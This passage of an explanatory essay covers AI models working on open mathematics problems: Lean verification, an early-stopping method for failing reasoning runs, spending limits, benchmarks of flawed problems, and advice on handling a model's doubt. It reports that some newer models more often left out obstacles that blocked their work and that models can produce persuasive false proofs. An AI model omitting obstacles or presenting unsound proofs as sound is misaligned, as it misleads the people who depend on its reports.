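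Some results are easy to check without Lean. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers keys. The AES attack is far too slow to run, so people have to check the argument. He adds that even models that are good at producing real results are much better at producing misleading ones that look real.

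In the remarks by Alon and colleagues, Melanie Matchett Wood warns that AI may convince people more easily than it finds correct proofs, and that mathematicians are not sufficiently prepared. Her warning applies to this kind of result. In the example, if false proofs became more persuasive, so that a reviewer passed 30% of them instead of 10%, the share of proofs passing one review that are correct would fall from 66% to 39%. Victor Wang notes in the same remarks that checking the unit distance proof went relatively smoothly because the argument fits in a few pages, and that people may have been less willing to check a longer one.

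Lean removes the need to judge whether an argument is persuasive, but someone still has to check that the model proved the right statement. Adamczewski and Bloom used a program called Comparator, which accepts a submission only if the theorem is identical to a trusted copy, the definitions behind it are unchanged, and the proof adds no assumptions beyond Lean's standard three. The trusted copy must also mean what mathematicians intended. One Erdős problem asks about the "density" of a set. An AI system disproved the statement under one reading of that word and proved it under another, while a third reading remains open. Lean can also reject a correct argument because the model failed to formalize it.

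### A rule for stopping early

*Stop Before You Fail* takes the model's doubt as a reason to stop. It tests two ways to predict failure with four open-weight reasoning models, mainly on about 120 competition problems. One uses phrases in the trace:

1. For each model, find the phrases that best predict whether its answers are right, and sort them into confident ones, such as "no mistake", and uncertain ones, such as "I'm stuck".
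2. Divide the trace into 50 equal stages and measure how often each kind of phrase occurs in each stage.
3. Calculate the share of stages so far in which uncertain phrases were more common than confident ones.
4. If that share exceeds a threshold, stop the model, tell it that the question is beyond its capability, and ask for a short outline of a possible approach.

If uncertain phrases were more common in seven of the first ten stages, the share is 0.7, so a threshold of 0.6 would stop the run there.

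The other method applies a linear classifier to the activations at the last token of the prompt. If the classifier predicts failure, the software starts the model's trace with a statement that the model cannot solve the problem, so the admission of failure comes from the software. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes contradicted the statement and started reasoning again. The researchers also invited the models to admit when a problem was too hard, but no model did so on any problem it failed.

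The table shows the method that saved more tokens for each model, with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Model and method | Failures caught | Solved problems stopped | Accuracy lost | Tokens saved, failed problems | Tokens saved, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, phrases | 100% | 0% | 0 points | 63% | 21% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, activations | 98% | 4% | 3.1 points | 70% | 16% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, activations | 97% | 2% | 0.9 points | 86% | 42% |
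| QwQ-32B, activations | 97% | 0% | 0 points | 94% | 28% |

The paper's abstract gives the savings as 62.7–93.6%, but that range covers only the problems the models got wrong. Someone running the method on a mixed list would save 16–42%.

The detection rates also look too high. Catching every failure without stopping any success would mean 100% accuracy, but the phrase method was about 86% accurate when the researchers used separate problems to build the phrase lists, set the thresholds and test the method. The lower figure is the safer estimate. Using the method while a model is still reasoning would be even harder, because nobody knows where a trace's first stage ends until the trace is finished.

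The activation classifier was 97–99% accurate on the mixed competition problems, but 70–89% accurate within GSM8K, where the problems are more alike. The drop suggests that the classifier partly separates hard contest problems from easy ones, and the researchers acknowledge that its signals may reflect difficulty. To test it on new material, they trained it on Humanity's Last Exam and applied it to GSM8K and AIME. It caught 90–100% of the failures there, but a classifier that always predicts failure would catch 100%, and they don't report how many solved problems theirs would have stopped.

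That distinction matters for open problems because if a model solves 2% of them, a rule that stops every attempt is right 98% of the time but finds no solutions. The paper also counts a problem as unsolved if the model fails in a single run where it always picks its most likely token, although it might have solved the problem in other runs.

### Runs that a stopping rule would have ended

Nobody has applied *Stop Before You Fail* to an attempt at an open problem that later succeeded. Its phrase method requires the full reasoning trace, and its other method requires the model's activations. Neither is public for the famous successes.

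A weakness of the activation method is that it reads only the prompt, so it gives the same verdict on every attempt that uses the same prompt. GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture in one of three attempts. If all three had used the same prompt, the method would have either stopped all three and lost the proof or let the two failed attempts run.

A simpler rule, a spending limit, nearly ended a successful run. Adamczewski and Bloom meant to stop each attempt at $300, but OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so they used an older model's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, and failed attempts cost around $560. In one run that went over $300, the model disproved a conjecture about sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums, at a cost of $405. The conjecture dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". A correct limit would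 have stopped the run before the model found the answer, so the benchmark score excludes the result.

The limit was still reasonable for someone who wanted as many proofs as possible for a fixed sum. With a true $300 limit, the benchmark run would have cost about $20,000 and resolved two conjectures, or $10,000 each. The actual run cost about $37,000 and resolved three, or $12,400 each. In general, if a rule saves a share s of total spending and stops a share g of the runs that would have succeeded, the number of proofs per dollar changes by a factor of

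(1 − g) / (1 − s)

This factor is above 1 whenever s is larger than g. With s at about 0.45 and g at 1/3, it is about 1.2. The formula assumes the saved money goes to other attempts that are just as promising. Someone who cares about one particular problem has no such alternative, so stopping a run that would have succeeded is a much greater loss for them.

False stops may also be most common where they matter most, on open problems that a model can only just solve. In *Stop Before You Fail*, the solved problems that looked most like failures to the classifier took 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as the other solved problems. An open problem just within a model's ability would probably also take many tokens and look like a failure.

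### Admitting failure, from 2025 to 2026

In evaluations on olympiad problems in 2025, none of the reasoning models recognised that its failed proofs were wrong, but there were signs of change that summer. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*, Noam Brown of OpenAI describes a Stanford mathematics professor who sent him the same unsolved problem after each release of a reasoning model. Each time, Brown sent back the model's output and the professor told him it was wrong. The model that OpenAI had entered in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad still couldn't solve the problem, but it recognised that it couldn't. It also gave "no answer" to the hardest olympiad problem that year.

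This is encouraging, but it is anecdotal evidence from two problems. A model could produce the same result by declining more often in general, including on problems it could solve. To tell the difference, OpenAI would have to report how often the model declined problems it solved on other attempts.

First Proof came half a year later, and the models its organisers tested still offered proofs for every problem. They may have been weaker than OpenAI's olympiad model, which was not yet public in 2025. OpenAI's own First Proof model was still in training, and OpenAI researcher James Lee described the goal as a model that could think for many hours and "remain highly confident in its conclusions". That confidence is useful if training also makes the conclusions right, but if it doesn't, readers lose the expressions of doubt that could have warned them of errors.

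Newer models can also get worse at reporting what went wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compared the two new models with GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The result may not extend to mathematics, where the equivalent failure would be a proof that skips a step the model couldn't establish. A model can become more willing to write "no answer" and still leave obstacles out of the answers it does give, so researchers need to test these behaviors separately.

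### Problems with no answer

Doubt is the right response to a question that has no valid answer. For *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary problems to create 1,129 flawed ones. In one, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds on rent and donates three quarters of the rest. He then gives his daughter $700 when he has only $500 left, so the calculation ends at −$200. Other problems lack information or contain contradictions.

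Nineteen models received both versions of each problem. A response to the flawed version earned one point for identifying and explaining the flaw, half a point for partly doing so, and no points for missing it.

| Model | Accuracy on the original problems | Average score on the flawed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 0.82 |
| Grok-3-Reasoning | 94% | 0.89 |

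The first two are not reasoning models. Qwen2.5-Math was slightly better than GPT-4o at solving the original problems but much worse at noticing flaws, so skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee skill at judging them. DeepSeek-R1 helped write the flawed problems, and another DeepSeek model did the grading, so the DeepSeek scores may be a little high. All of these models are old as of late 2026.

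Reasoning models wrote many more phrases of reconsideration, such as "I misunderstood", on the flawed problems than on the originals. The other types of model didn't show this pattern. Repeated reconsideration can therefore be a sign of a flawed problem. But the reasoning models often failed to act on this sign and repeated themselves instead. On one version of Zaid's problem, a model alternated between apologies and new attempts for more than 14,000 tokens.

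Lists of open problems also contain impossible tasks. Some collections ask for an object, such as a graph with certain properties, that may not exist. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems in one such collection, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, are unsolvable. Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark mostly avoids this by accepting either a proof or a disproof. For example, it includes three conjectures about the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. The conjectures are that the answer is exactly 5, exactly 6 and exactly 7, so at least two are false. A model that keeps failing to prove one of the three may be failing because no proof exists.

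### What to do when a model writes "this is too hard"

1. **Ask what the doubt is based on.** A model that cites the problem's fame or other people's failures has given you little to act on. Ask for the first step that fails and the smallest case in which it fails, so that you can check the obstacle yourself.

2. **Check the question.** Look for missing conditions, try small cases, and search for an existing solution. If the model has only tried to prove the statement, ask it to look for a counterexample.

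3. **Ask for a record of the attempt.** It should list each approach, the reason the model dropped it, and the strongest result the model actually proved. Save it outside the session. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that when software summarizes a long session to free up space, the summary can leave out why a fix failed. Then check at least one of the reasons, since a HAWK agent rejected an idea that worked.

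4. **Start fresh attempts.** Use new sessions, and leave the earlier verdict out of the prompt. Give the record of failed approaches to some sessions but not to others, so that one mistaken rejection doesn't spread to all of them. A few failures prove little. After three independent failures, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is still 63%. After ten it is 26%, and after thirty it is about 10%.

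5. **Compare the chance of success with the full cost.** Another attempt is worthwhile if pV is greater than c + qk, where V is what a correct proof is worth to you and the other letters have the same meaning as before. Suppose a proof is worth $50,000 and an attempt costs $300. If Lean can check the result, you should continue as long as the chance of success is above 0.6%. If each claim needs a $30,000 check by hand and the model offers false proofs in 10% of its failures, the chance has to be above 14%.

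6. **Continue if the work is changing.** Good reasons include a new partial result that you have checked, an obstacle that turned out not to be real, or an approach that no session has tried. More determined language in the trace is not a good reason.

7. **Stop if separate sessions reach the same obstacle and you have confirmed it,** or if you would have no way to check a proof. Stop too if the upper limit from step 4 is below the chance you need in step 5.

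8. **Be more suspicious of a proof that follows pressure.** Give it to a new session that doesn't know which answer you want, and ask for the first error. Use Lean if you can, and compare the formal statement with the original question. If you can't use Lean, find an expert before you announce anything.

9. **Write down the model, the budget and the date.** A decision to stop applies only to that model and that amount of work. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, and GPT-6 Astra resolved two with the same budget, so a problem worth solving is worth trying again when a stronger model comes out.
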